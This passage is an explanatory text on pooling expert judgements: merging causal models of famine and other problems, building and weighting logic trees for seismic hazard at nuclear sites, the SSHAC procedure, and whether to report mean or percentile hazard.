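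Bradley and colleagues want a pool to preserve the shared independences that rest on a shared belief about causes, but not necessarily the others. Probabilities alone don't show which are which. For example, three experts might all think that X and Y are independent once Z is known, while one thinks X causes Y through Z, another thinks Y causes X through Z, and the third thinks all three are unrelated. This resembles Mongin's spurious unanimity, since the experts agree for incompatible reasons.

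They therefore propose asking the experts for the causes directly. First, each expert draws a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and the analyst merges these graphs into one. Next, for each variable, the analyst pools the experts' probabilities under every combination of its direct causes. The analyst then multiplies the results across variables to get the pooled distribution. Any independence built into the merged graph also holds in this distribution.

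Suppose the merged graph for famine has rainfall affecting crops, crops affecting political conflict, and both crops and conflict affecting famine. If each variable has two levels, each expert must supply nine probabilities instead of the 15 needed to describe every combination. The questions are also easier, because an expert can estimate the chance of a good harvest after poor rain but would struggle to estimate the chance of good rain, a poor harvest, little conflict and a famine all occurring together. The agency can also rely mostly on the climatologist for rainfall and the political scientist for conflict.

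Merging the graphs is harder than it looks. Suppose that three experts hold these views:

- Expert 1 thinks that poor crops cause famine and famine causes conflict.
- Expert 2 thinks that famine causes conflict and conflict causes poor crops.
- Expert 3 thinks that conflict causes poor crops and poor crops cause famine.

Each of the three arrows has two votes out of three. A majority vote therefore produces a loop in which poor crops cause famine, famine causes conflict and conflict causes poor crops, although no expert drew a loop. Bradley and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more variables, no rule can accept every combination of loop-free graphs, always produce a loop-free graph, decide each arrow only by the experts' opinions of that arrow while treating "yes" and "no" alike, and avoid always copying one expert's graph.

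Of the solutions they discuss, the best is probably for the experts to agree on the order in which the variables are settled, and that causes come before their effects. Loops then can't arise, whatever share of the votes an arrow needs. Without such agreement, the analyst can require a large majority for each arrow. With *m* variables, this rules out loops only if an arrow needs the votes of more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the experts, which is three quarters for the four famine variables and 90% for ten. She could also settle the arrows one at a time and reject any that would close a loop, but then whoever chooses the order can manipulate the result. Or one trusted expert could draw the graph while everyone contributes probabilities.

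Requiring a large majority for each causal arrow can erase a belief that all the experts share. Suppose they all think drought leads to famine, but some think it does so through crop failure, others through livestock deaths and others through migration. No arrow gets enough votes, so the merged graph shows no connection between drought and famine.

This can create the opposite of the linear pool's error. Suppose two experts each give poor crops a 50% chance, conflict a 50% chance and both together a 40% chance. One thinks poor crops cause conflict, and the other thinks conflict ruins the crops. Neither arrow has a majority, so the merged graph contains neither, and the procedure treats crops and conflict as independent. It then gives both together a 25% chance, although both experts said 40%. Bradley and colleagues recognise the general danger but leave open how to find a rule that is neither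 too strict nor too lenient about accepting arrows.

A further difficulty, which they also leave open, seems worse for rival camps. In the second stage, experts must give probabilities within a graph that they may reject. Suppose that the merged graph has poor crops causing conflict, but one expert thinks that conflict ruins crops and poor crops have no effect on conflict. She gives conflict a 30% chance, and thinks a poor harvest has an 80% chance if there is conflict and a 40% chance otherwise. The analyst asks her how likely conflict is, given a poor harvest. Bradley and colleagues distinguish three things she could take the question to mean:

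- If it asks what a poor harvest would tell her, she should say 46%, because a poor harvest is a sign of conflict.
- If it asks what would happen if something else ruined the harvest, she should say 30%, because in her view the harvest has no effect on conflict.
- If it asks her to assume that the merged graph is correct, her own beliefs do not settle the answer.

An analyst who doesn't specify the meaning may average 46% from one expert with 30% from another who holds the same beliefs. Even if the analyst does specify it, an expert who thinks the model has the causal arrow backwards has no good way to contribute. The two-stage procedure therefore works better when experts share most of a causal graph and disagree about the numbers than when they disagree about the graph's structure.

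### Merge only the models that fit together

In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020), Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern take a more cautious approach and merge experts' causal models only if the models are compatible. They consider a policymaker choosing an intervention, such as a way to reduce deaths in a famine. They assume that each expert supplies a causal graph and equations that determine each variable's value from the values of its causes.

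Two models are compatible only if, for each variable they share, one model is at least as detailed as the other. Roughly, this means the models give the variable the same value whenever an intervention sets the other shared variables to the same values, and the variable's direct causes in the simpler model are its nearest shared causes in the more detailed one. The merged model takes each shared variable's equation from the more detailed model. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that conclusions drawn from either model still hold in the merged one when background factors that only one model includes are set to default values. The merged model can also predict the effects of interventions that neither original model covers.

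One of their examples concerns domestic violence. One expert thinks arrest policy affects the amount of violence, violence affects whether victims call the police, and these calls affect arrests. Another draws an arrow directly from violence to arrests, and thinks arrests affect repeat violence through formal and informal sanctions. If the equations match, the models can be merged, because the first expert has filled in a step that the second left out. The merged model uses the first expert's account of how violence leads to arrest and the second's account of what arrest does.

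Some famine models are incompatible. If one expert thinks that conflict causes famine only by damaging crops, and another thinks that conflict causes famine directly without affecting crops, neither model is a more detailed version of the other. Alrajeh and colleagues would not look for a compromise between them. They claim that their method meets all of Bradley and colleagues' requirements except the neutral treatment of "yes" and "no", a requirement they consider unreasonable. But the method merges only compatible experts' models, so it avoids the impossibility theorem largely by excluding the cases that cause the problem.

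Experts can name different causes without disagreeing. Alrajeh and colleagues compare two accounts of how prisoners become radicalised, one from a Pennsylvania prison and one from the Texas prison system. Both name prison disorder as a cause, but the Pennsylvania account traces it to corruption, lax management and free movement, while the Texas account traces it to deprivation, rapid growth in inmate numbers and the use of inmates to keep order. The two experts might accept all six causes if asked. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore offer a weaker test of compatibility, and they also suggest splitting models into parts, so that a policymaker can merge the parts that fit even if others don't. The two accounts pass the weaker test, but the merged model makes no prediction for some combinations of causes. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg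 and Halpern, 2020) offers another definition of compatibility for experts whose graphs differ because they have concentrated on different things.

Goudie and colleagues' method for joining statistical models also preserves what each model implies once the shared quantity is known. In their influenza example, one model estimates intensive-care admissions from weekly patient counts, and another uses separate evidence about the severity of the infection. They pool only what the two models imply about a lower limit on total admissions. This works if the models describe different parts of the world and are independent once the shared quantity is known, but it doesn't help with rival accounts of the same part.

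Alrajeh and colleagues handle incompatible models by giving each one a probability. A policymaker states how confident she is in each expert, treats the experts' chances of being right as independent, and rules out any combination of experts who can't all be right. In their example, she has 40% confidence in an expert who thinks conflict causes famine by damaging crops, 60% in one who thinks it causes famine directly, and 50% in a third who agrees with the second but adds that corruption causes conflict.

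| Who is right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first expert | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 14% |
| Only the second expert | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |
| Only the third expert | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 21% |
| The second and third experts | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |

Each probability is its product divided by the products' total, 0.56. If each policy works whenever its mechanism is real, protecting food deliveries from the fighting has an 86% chance of helping and protecting farms has a 14% chance. The policymaker can compare these chances with the policies' costs without blending the two theories.

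The method's weakness is that it assumes the experts' chances of being right are independent. Suppose that three experts in one camp hold the same model, one expert in another camp holds a rival model, and the policymaker has 50% confidence in each expert. The method counts the larger camp as wrong only if all three of its members are wrong, so it gives their model seven times the probability of its rival, or 87.5%. An equal-weight linear pool would give it 75%. But people who share a model are right or wrong together, so the method overweights the larger camp even more than the headcount that Keith objected to. The policymaker could fix this by treating each camp as one expert.

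### Whether a pool should preserve independence at all

This effort may be unnecessary if the linear pool's extra dependence is correct. Genest and Wagner took their theorem as a reason to stop requiring pools to preserve independence, and a good argument supports their view.

Suppose two people have examined a bent coin. One is sure it lands heads 90% of the time, and the other is sure it does so 10% of the time. Both know that one toss doesn't affect the next. A listener who trusts them equally should give heads a 50% chance on the first toss, but if it lands heads she should give it 82% on the second, because the first toss is evidence about which person is right. She should give ten heads in a row about 17%. If she pooled each toss separately and multiplied the results, she would give it 0.1%, which is far too low. In this case she should keep the dependence between tosses that the linear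 pool produces.

Bradley and colleagues reply that experts who agree about causes should not be overruled. But the linear pool is compatible with their agreement if the listener interprets it properly. She still believes that one toss has no effect on the next, and her 82% reflects her doubt about which expert has described the coin correctly. The two sides disagree partly because one is asking what the experts believe about the world and the other is asking what a listener should infer from events.

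Their concern is more serious when someone wants to change events rather than predict them. In the aid agency's linear pool, the chance of instability is 82% with a drought and 18% without one. Both experts think that preventing a drought, perhaps by seeding clouds, would not reduce the risk of instability, but an official who saw only those figures might conclude that it would reduce the risk greatly. Rain that the agency caused would also be no evidence that the optimist was right, so the chance of instability should stay at 50%.

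The analyst can prevent this error by adding a variable to the causal graph for which expert is right, with arrows to both drought and instability. Drought and instability are then independent given which expert is right, as both experts think, and they are correlated in the pool only because the analyst doesn't know which one is. The agency should update its probabilities for this variable if it observes a drought, but not if it prevents one. This approach keeps the shared independence that Bradley and colleagues want to protect and the dependence that Genest and Wagner were willing to accept.

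An analyst who uses a single variable assumes that one expert is right about everything, which corresponds to a *q* of 1. If the experts' errors on drought and instability are unrelated, she should use a separate variable for each event, which gives the same 25% as pooling the steps. Seismic hazard analysts make a similar choice when they decide whether the branches of a logic tree should vary together. If the analyst can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth, she should report both 41% and 25% and explain that the gap depends on whether an expert who is right about the weather is likely to be right about politics too.

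## Weight rival models with a logic tree

The aid agency that cannot tell which famine expert is right can calculate the risk under each expert's model and track how likely each expert is to be right. Engineers who design nuclear power stations and bridges to survive earthquakes do something similar on a larger scale. They list the rival models at each stage of a calculation, weight each one, and run the calculation for every combination. They call the branching diagram of these choices a logic tree, which Kulkarni and colleagues proposed using for earthquakes in 1984.

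The calculation itself is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis. The analyst first works out where earthquakes could happen around a site, and how often earthquakes of each size happen there. She then needs a ground-motion model, which is a formula that predicts the shaking at the site from an earthquake's size and distance. Similar earthquakes can shake a site very differently, so the formula gives a probability distribution for the shaking instead of one value. For any level of shaking *a*, she multiplies each earthquake's yearly rate by the chance that it would shake the site harder than *a*, and adds up the results:

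yearly rate of exceeding *a* = Σ *rateᵢ* · *P*(shaking above *a*, given earthquake *i*).

Repeating this for every level of shaking gives a hazard curve, which falls as the shaking gets stronger.

### Build a small tree

Suppose that geologists disagree about the earthquakes near a planned power station.

- The fault model holds that a fault 10 km away produces a magnitude 7 earthquake about once every 2,000 years.
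- The scattered model holds that the fault is dead, but that magnitude 6 earthquakes strike about 30 km away about once a century.

Seismologists also disagree about the shaking, which they measure as a fraction of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. The lower ground-motion model predicts median shaking of 0.30*g* for the magnitude 7 earthquake and 0.08*g* for a magnitude 6 earthquake. The higher model predicts 1.5 times as much for both. In each model, the logarithm of the shaking follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6.

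The analyst gives the fault model a weight of 60% and the scattered model 40%, then gives the lower ground-motion model 70% and the higher one 30%. A path through the tree takes one branch at each node, and its weight is the product of the weights along it. On the path with the fault model and the lower ground-motion model, the magnitude 7 earthquake has a 75% chance of shaking the site harder than 0.2*g*, so such shaking should happen 0.75/2,000 times a year, or 37.5 times in 100,000 years. The same steps give the rates for the other paths.

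| Path | Weight | Times in 100,000 years above 0.1*g* | Above 0.2*g* | Above 0.4*g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, lower shaking | 42% | 48.3 | 37.5 | 15.8 |
| Fault, higher shaking | 18% | 49.7 | 45.6 | 28.9 |
| Scattered, lower shaking | 28% | 355 | 63.4 | 3.7 |
| Scattered, higher shaking | 12% | 619 | 197 | 22.4 |

Each row contains three points on one hazard curve, so the tree produces four curves. The scattered model predicts far more weak shaking, but the fault model predicts more of the strong shaking that damages reactors. If the engineers design for the shaking that the site exceeds once in 10,000 years, the design values for the four paths are 0.50*g*, 0.75*g*, 0.32*g* and 0.48*g*, in the order of the table. They can also average the rates by weight to get the mean hazard. On this average, the site exceeds 0.2*g* about 65 times in 100,000 years.

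This is the model averaging that Draper describes, applied to two choices at once, so each path treats the fault as either active or inactive. The weights represent lack of knowledge, which a trench dug across the fault might reduce. The standard deviation of 0.6 represents chance variation, so every path's calculation includes it, and it has no branches of its own in this tree.

### Where the weights come from

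Often the weights are an analyst's judgement after reading the literature. A US Department of Energy standard for its nuclear sites (DOE, 1995) describes a weight as the relative credibility of an alternative given the available data. The standard also orders a tree from general questions to specific ones, so that later weights can depend on earlier branches. For example, the weights on how large an earthquake a fault can produce apply only on the branches where the fault is active.

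Analysts can also test the models against recordings. In *Toward a ground-motion logic tree for probabilistic seismic hazard assessment in Europe*, Delavaud, Cotton and colleagues (2012) used exclusion rules to cut a list of over 250 published ground-motion models to 19 for the most active regions, eight for subduction zones (where one plate slides under another) and six for stable regions. Six experts then weighted the candidates. Separately, the team scored each model by its average log-likelihood, which is high if the model gave high probability to the shaking that instruments recorded. The team used both sets of results to agree on the final models and, in most cases, their weights.

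There is no obvious way to turn such a score into a weight. Suppose one model's curve is on average 10% higher than another's at the recorded values. After 100 independent recordings, Raiffa's rule would give the better model odds of almost 14,000 to 1, whereas weights proportional to the average heights would give it only 52%. Recordings from one earthquake share that earthquake's peculiarities, so they aren't independent, and applying Raiffa's rule as if they were would give the better model far too much weight. But a weight of 52% ignores nearly all the evidence in the recordings.

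A bigger problem is that few recordings come from large, nearby earthquakes. *The Ground-Motion Characterization Model for the 2022 New Zealand National Seismic Hazard* (Bradley, Bora and colleagues, 2024) describes a database of 32,349 recordings from 5,067 earthquakes. Few of them were made within 50 km of an earthquake above magnitude 6, the kind that dominates the hazard in New Zealand's cities. A model that predicts distant tremors well may still be poor at predicting the shaking from these earthquakes.

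New Zealand therefore used formal elicitation with performance scores, a method that gives more influence to experts who do well on test questions. For ordinary earthquakes in the crust, the experts weighted seven ground-motion models. Five were conventional published models, and the team had agreed in advance to treat these as a group and divide the group's weight equally. The other two were new models built for New Zealand, and together they received about two thirds of the weight, leaving about one third for the group of five. For subduction earthquakes, the experts could weight four models however they liked, and each model received about a quarter of the weight.

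These weights are very close to an equal split among the options the experts were given. For crustal earthquakes there were three options: two new models and a group of the other five. For subduction earthquakes there were four. If the crustal form had listed all seven models separately, an equal split would have given the two new models a combined 29% instead of 67%. Bradley and colleagues think many of the experts probably did suggest uniform weights for the subduction models.

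The experts may have had no preference, but Runge and Scherbaum (2012), in *The Quantification of Consistent Subjective Logic Tree Branch Weights for PSHA*, describe a known bias that would have the same effect. People tend to start with equal weights for all branches and then adjust them, usually by too little, so each branch gets less weight the more branches there are. Their remedy is a computer program that shows an expert a few models at a time. The expert gives only the relative weights of those models, and the program finds the full set of weights that best fits the answers and measures how far the answers contradict each other.

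### Near-copies, missing models and linked choices

If the two ground-motion models had equal weights and someone published a slight revision of the one with the higher prediction, an analyst who gave all three equal weight would raise the higher prediction's share from a half to two thirds without anyone learning anything about earthquakes. Logic trees have this problem with publications, as the sea-level study of Titus and Narayanan did with people.

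Four of New Zealand's five conventional models came out of the same research project, and the fifth was adapted from the predecessor of one of those four. Grouping them was therefore sensible, since equal weights for all seven models would have given these five 71% of the weight. But grouping requires the analyst to know which models are related. Cotton, Scherbaum and colleagues (2006), in *Criteria for selecting and adjusting ground-motion models for specific target regions*, point out that there is no agreed way to measure how much two models depend on each other when their data or formulas overlap.

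A tree can also leave out the model that turns out to be right. To make this less likely, Cotton and colleagues include published models unless the analyst has a reason to exclude them. They give the example of using Turkish models in a Californian study. These models reflect a large 1999 earthquake that occurred on a fault much like the San Andreas and shook the ground less than expected. California had few recordings of earthquakes that size, so leaving out the Turkish models would have meant ignoring the possibility that its next large earthquake will be similar.

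The European tree may well have been too narrow. John Douglas, one of the six experts who weighted its models, later compared its hazard estimates with those of single-site studies in *Capturing geographically-varying uncertainty in earthquake ground motion models*. He worked backwards from each study's results to the uncertainty in its predictions of median shaking. For the Mühleberg nuclear power station in Switzerland, the standard deviation of the logarithm was 0.18 in the European model, a factor of 1.2 in shaking, and 0.41 in a Swiss study called PEGASOS, a factor of 1.5. These figures are rough because his method assumes that all the uncertainty in the hazard comes from the ground-motion models. Douglas accepts that the site studies' ranges might be too wide, but thinks the European range was too narrow, particularly in stable regions with few data.

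The analyst must also decide which choices to link. Suppose the fault is active, its earthquakes add to the scattered ones, and the two ground-motion models have equal weight. If she uses the same ground-motion model for both kinds of earthquake, shaking above 0.4*g* happens either 19.5 or 51.3 times in 100,000 years. If she chooses separately for each kind, there are two more paths, with rates of 38.2 and 32.6. The average is 35.4 either way, but separate choices halve the weight of the two extreme results. With ten earthquake sources and a separate choice for each, the chance that the higher model applies to all of them would be one in 1,024.

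In the famine example, the same decision changed the average from 25% to 41% because the probabilities were multiplied. Here the rates are added, so only the spread changes, and an analyst who looks only at the average will not notice the mistake.

As with the famine experts, how closely to link the choice of model across earthquakes depends on why the models differ. If rock in the region transmits waves unusually well, the model that predicts stronger shaking should be right for every earthquake there, but if one fault breaks in an unusual way, that model may be right only for that fault. New Zealand's analysts took a middle position and narrowed the range in their two new models because errors for different earthquakes are only partly correlated.

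### Choosing the models can matter more than weighting them

Delavaud and colleagues tested several sets of weights on European hazard maps where the team had not agreed on one, and found that the weights mattered less than the choice of models. Cotton and colleagues cite two studies from 2005 with similar results, and add that the weights matter less as the number of models grows. In the small tree, moving 20 percentage points of weight from the fault model to the scattered model raises the average rate for 0.2*g* by 19%. Leaving out the scattered model instead lowers the original rate by 39%, and leaving out the fault model raises it by 58%.

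Leaving a model out gives it a weight of zero, so it makes sense that selection matters so much. Yet selection often gets less scrutiny than weighting. Experts may argue for a day over whether to give a model a weight of 20% or 30%, after a colleague has removed a dozen others for poor documentation. Motaghed, Eftekhari and colleagues (2023) found in *Logic tree branches’ weights in the probabilistic seismic hazard analysis* that different approaches to selecting and weighting models changed the predicted shaking at a site in Tehran by up to 50%.

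Analysts also change models before weighting them. In New Zealand, the team adjusted the subduction models because some of them ignored how quickly waves weaken beneath the volcanic region behind the subduction zone. It also reduced the chance variation in most of its models to allow for the behaviour of soft soil under strong shaking. Theory and data supported both changes, but the team made them after finding that the unadjusted models gave hazard estimates it considered unrealistically high. The changes were probably an improvement, but analysts who look for errors only when a result seems too high will tend to get results that are too low.

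### Scale one model up and down

Some analysts start from one good model, called the backbone, instead of collecting published ones. They add branches that multiply its predictions by fixed factors to cover the uncertainty about its median. New Zealand's two new crustal models were backbones, each with three branches at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of this uncertainty, weighted 30%, 40% and 30%. If the natural logarithm of the median has a standard deviation of 0.4, the branches multiply the predicted shaking by 0.6, 1 and 1.67. Together they keep 98.5% of the variance of the logarithm's full normal distribution.

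A backbone makes the range of predictions an explicit choice. With a collection of published models, the range depends on who happened to publish. The 2014 US national hazard model had to deal with this because its five models for the western states were too similar. Their developers had used similar data and had talked to each other a lot. The US analysts therefore gave each model an extra branch above and another below, which multiplied or divided its predictions by

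exp(0.4 · √(*n*/*N*)),

where *N* is the number of earthquakes in the data with a given range of magnitudes and distances, and *n* is the number of magnitude 7 or greater earthquakes recorded within 10 km. For these large nearby earthquakes the factor is about 1.5. For a range with four times as many earthquakes, it falls to about 1.2.

Douglas likes the idea that uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but considers the starting factor of 1.5 arbitrary. The factor would be the same whether the data contained one large nearby earthquake or several hundred. In his own proposal for Europe, the scaled branches start with weights that represent a wide range of possibilities. Recordings from each country then update the weights, so the range narrows only where there are data.

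Scaling a backbone model turns a choice between models into uncertainty about a parameter, as Box and Tiao's analysis of Darwin's plants did. This works if the rivals disagree mainly about how strong the shaking is. It can't represent a rival that predicts stronger shaking near the fault but weaker shaking far away, because no single multiplier produces that pattern. Scaling also can't settle whether the fault is active. New Zealand kept the conventional models alongside its backbones, partly because it had little time to explore the backbones' effects and didn't want to change its method too much at once. Its previous national models had used only one ground-motion model.

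### Livermore, EPRI and Expert 5

The finding that weights matter less than selection may not hold when one model is far from the others. Two studies of nuclear sites in the eastern United States showed that a single expert can have a large influence.

In 1989, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published a study for the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, covering all 69 sites east of the Rocky Mountains with operating nuclear power stations. The Livermore team questioned experts individually, one panel on the sources of earthquakes and another on ground motion, and combined their answers. The same year, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the electricity industry funds, published its study of most of the same sites. EPRI put its earthquake-source experts into teams, and its own analysts combined a small set of ground-motion models.

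*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the studies' mean hazard curves differed significantly at most sites, though the medians were much closer. The difference caused "considerable consternation" because it had implications for policy, and several attempts to explain it did not fully succeed.

Livermore's fifth ground-motion expert was part of the explanation. DOE (1992) noted that this expert's input could dominate the upper part of Livermore's range, especially at rock sites. Suppose that four experts' models imply that a level of shaking happens once in 100,000 years, and a fifth expert's model implies once in 5,000. With equal weights, the average is 4.8 times in 100,000 years, with 83% of it coming from the fifth expert, while the median is still once in 100,000 years.

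Critics questioned how Expert 5 had built an eastern model from western recordings, and whether the model fitted eastern recordings as well as the other experts' models did. DOE concluded that Livermore's mean curve might not be realistic. It also had doubts about EPRI's study, because three ground-motion models might have been too few to cover the uncertainty. DOE considered the median curves from both studies the most stable.

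The poor fit of Expert 5's model to eastern recordings was evidence against it, though limited evidence because the region had produced few strong earthquakes. Expert 5's disagreement with four colleagues was not evidence against the model, since a lone expert can be right and the other four may have shared the same data. An analyst who reduces an expert's weight only because the expert is an outlier makes the tree more stable by removing the disagreement it was supposed to represent.

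### The SSHAC procedure

In 1993 the NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz. Some of those involved wanted it to settle which study was right. The committee concluded that the studies differed mainly because of procedure rather than earth science, so it decided to recommend a better method for future studies instead. It hoped that results from this method would stay stable for five to ten years unless important new information appeared.

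The procedure separates three roles that earlier studies often confused. A proponent argues for one model. A resource expert knows a particular set of data, such as the geology of a nearby fault. An evaluator listens to both, challenges them, and weights all the credible models, including any of her own. Scientists are used to being proponents, but an evaluator who gives her own model 100% of the weight contributes little.

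The committee also defined four levels of study, so that the effort can match the importance and difficulty of the question.

- At level 1, one person, the technical integrator, reads the literature and sets the weights.
- At level 2, the integrator also contacts proponents and resource experts.
- At level 3, the integrator brings them together to debate.
- At level 4, a panel of evaluators gives its own judgements, and a facilitator runs the discussions and combines the results.

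For example, an engineer assessing an ordinary bridge in Illinois could use level 1. If the bridge were the largest suspension bridge in the Midwest and its assessment depended on disputed evidence of huge prehistoric earthquakes, she could use level 3 for that dispute and level 1 for everything else.

At level 4, each evaluator gives her own distribution, then estimates the one that the whole informed technical community would give, meaning the community as if it had seen the same data and heard the same debates as the panel. The facilitator tries to create conditions in which equal weights for the evaluators are reasonable, and uses unequal weights only in the rare case that equal ones would misrepresent the community. The three sponsors took a firmer position, preferring to reduce the weight of an outlier that survived the discussion rather than let it dominate the final result.

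The NRC's 2012 guidance, which Douglas quotes, describes the target as the "centre, body and range" of technically defensible interpretations. Roughly, the centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range is how far the tails extend. PEGASOS, the Swiss study with the much wider range at Mühleberg, was a level 4 study.

SSHAC's method is better than counting experts because each evaluator has to consider every model, not just vote for her own. A second proponent of the scattered-earthquake model would not automatically raise its weight. This addresses only part of Keith's complaint about the sea-level study, because the evaluators are estimating what informed scientists believe, while the engineers want to know how often the ground will shake. Those beliefs match the real frequency only if the scientists are well calibrated, and large earthquakes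 in the eastern United States are too rare for anyone to check whether they are.

### Are the weights probabilities?

Analysts treat the weights in a logic tree as probabilities when they multiply them along paths and average rates. Probabilities that sum to one must cover possibilities that are mutually exclusive (no two can be true together) and collectively exhaustive (one of them must be true). Bommer and Scherbaum (2008) doubt that the branches of real logic trees meet either requirement, so they question whether the weights can be probabilities.

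In the small tree, the source models aren't mutually exclusive, because the fault could be active while scattered earthquakes also happen. They aren't exhaustive either, because there could be an undiscovered fault 5 km away. The ground-motion models meet these conditions even less well, since two formulas fitted to overlapping data are partly the same model, and probably neither is exactly true. Cotton and colleagues warned that the problem is not purely philosophical, because the interpretation of every hazard curve depends on it.

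Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replied that the objection holds only if a weight is the probability that a model is true. He argues that models are never true but some are better than others, so a weight is the probability that a model is the best of those considered. Exactly one branch must be the best, so the branches are mutually exclusive and exhaustive by definition.

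In principle, this also deals with near-copies. If an expert thinks the higher ground-motion model has a 50% chance of being the best, and someone then publishes a slight revision of it, the expert should split that 50% between the two versions. Giving every published model equal weight would break Musson's rule.

However, the best model on the list can still be bad. Douglas reports Bommer's objection that if a region has only one model, Musson's rule gives it a weight of 100%, which implies no uncertainty in exactly the places where scientists know least. Musson had partly anticipated this, arguing that analysts sometimes lack the means to express uncertainty that exists, so a second model may appear to increase uncertainty when it only lets them express what was already there. This explains why the tree is too narrow, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to use it. Bommer (2012), in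 *Challenges of Building Logic Trees for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, says that the branches and weights together must represent an underlying continuous distribution. On that view, an analyst with one model should add scaled branches around it, as the backbone method does.

Frank Scherbaum and Nicolas Kuehn raised another problem in a 2011 paper subtitled "Summing Up to One Is Not Enough". Analysts often score the models for quality and then divide each score by the total, which produces numbers that look like probabilities. Runge and Scherbaum, citing that paper, warn that this can make the hazard estimate look more robust than it is. Suppose an analyst scores ten models out of 1, giving one 0.9 and the rest 0.7. The best model's weight is 12.5%. If she lowers its score to 0.5, its weight falls only to 7.4%. The hazard estimate hardly changes because the scoring method pushes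 every weight towards 10%, whatever she believes about the models.

Analysts have not settled on one meaning for the weights. For Australia's 2018 national model, Geoscience Australia asked 17 experts for their degree of belief that each model was the "true" one, which is the meaning Musson rejected. The wording can matter a lot. Suppose a geologist thinks there is a 30% chance that the fault model is good enough to rely on, a 20% chance that the scattered model is, and a 50% chance that neither is. If an analyst asks which of the two is better, the geologist might well say 60% to 40%, which are the weights in the small tree. The engineers could not tell from that tree that the geologist sees a 50% chance that neither model is good enough. The analyst would have to ask for that 50% separately, and then either add a third source model or report that the hazard curves leave it out.

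## Read a logic tree by its mean or by its spread

An analyst who runs every path of a logic tree gets a set of weighted hazard curves, and the engineers want to know how often the shaking will exceed what their design can bear. Suppose a tree's three branches give these yearly rates for shaking above 0.4*g*.

| Weight | Yearly rate | Weight × rate |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.00001 | 0.0000045 |
| 45% | 0.0001 | 0.000045 |
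| 10% | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The mean hazard is the sum of the last column, about 0.00015, or once in 6,700 years. The branch with 10% of the weight contributes two thirds of it, and the other branches all have rates below the mean. The median is 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years.

Seismologists disagree about which of these figures to use. McGuire, Cornell and Toro argued in 2005 that the mean hazard is the hazard. Musson, who treats branch weights as probabilities, took the same side that year in *Against fractiles* (fractiles are percentiles). Also in 2005, Abrahamson and Bommer preferred to describe the hazard by the percentiles of the branches. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva call the two positions irreconcilable in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*.

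### The case for the mean

Anyone who compares costs with expected losses needs the mean. If shaking above 0.4*g* would cause damage *C*, branch *i* has weight *wᵢ* and its yearly rate is *λᵢ*, then

expected yearly loss = *C* · Σ *wᵢλᵢ* = *C* · mean hazard.

Suppose the damage would be £1 billion, and stronger foundations that would prevent it would cost £120,000 a year. The expected loss is £149,500 a year, so the foundations are worth buying. An owner who used the median would put the loss at £100,000 a year and wrongly reject them.

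A percentile also does not depend on how high the rates above it are. If the top branch had a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the mean would be seven times as high and the median would stay the same. The 84th percentile, which a cautious engineer might choose, is also 0.0001 in this tree, which is lower than the mean. If the branches' rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean exceeds the 84th percentile whenever the standard deviation of their natural logarithms is above 2.

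The median can be less stable than the mean, although DOE found it more stable when it compared the Livermore and EPRI studies. Moving six percentage points of weight from the middle branch to the lowest one cuts the median from 0.0001 to 0.00001 but lowers the mean by only 4%.

A review for the US National Academies argues that percentiles depend on how the analyst divides uncertainty between chance variation and lack of knowledge, while the mean hardly does. Suppose a large earthquake strikes a region once in 1,000 years on average, and only those in a tenth of the region are close enough to damage a power station. If each earthquake strikes at a random place, the rate of potentially damaging earthquakes is 0.0001 a year, with no spread. If they all come from one fault whose location is unknown, there is a 10% chance that the rate is 0.001 and a 90% chance that it is zero. The mean is 0.0001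 in both cases, but the median drops from 0.0001 to zero. An analyst can therefore change the percentiles a great deal by adding detail to her model, even if she knows nothing about the faults.

Some people think that all probability is degree of belief. On this view, according to slides from ReLUIS (2023), an Italian earthquake-engineering network, chance variation does not exist, all uncertainty is lack of knowledge, and only the mean hazard makes sense. A person then has one degree of belief that the station will be damaged next year, and how the branches spread around their mean does not change it.

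### What the mean leaves out

Like any pooled probability, the mean does not show whether the models agree. Marzocchi and Montanari (2026) consider reporting a single hazard curve legitimate only when the models' curves lie close together.

The spread also indicates how much the mean could change. If geologists ruled out the top branch of the tree above, the mean would fall from 0.00015 to 0.000055. If they confirmed it, the mean would rise to 0.001. Marzocchi and colleagues note that when two sites have the same mean, future studies are more likely to revise the hazard at the one with the wider spread. A regulator with money to investigate only one site would want to know which has the wider spread.

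For the owner of a single station, ignoring the spread does little harm. The chance of at least one exceedance in 50 years is 0.73% calculated branch by branch and 0.74% calculated from the mean alone. The spread matters more to a regulator responsible for 100 such stations, if they are far enough apart that no earthquake affects two of them and the same branch is right for all of them. The chance of three or more exceedances in 50 years is then about 9% under the whole tree and 4% under the mean, because a mistake about the model would affect every station at once.

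### One unknown coin

Marzocchi and colleagues trace the dispute to a confusion between two situations. Tim has two biased coins, which land heads with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. Tom has three, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. Either boy is equally likely to toss next, and he is equally likely to pick any of his own coins. Tim's coins therefore have a probability of 1/4 each and Tom's have 1/6 each, so the chance of heads is

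(0.4 + 0.3)/4 + (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.8)/6 = 0.54.

If someone picks the boy and the coin again before every toss, about 54% of a long series will be heads. The average is then a real frequency, and the tree covers everything that can happen.

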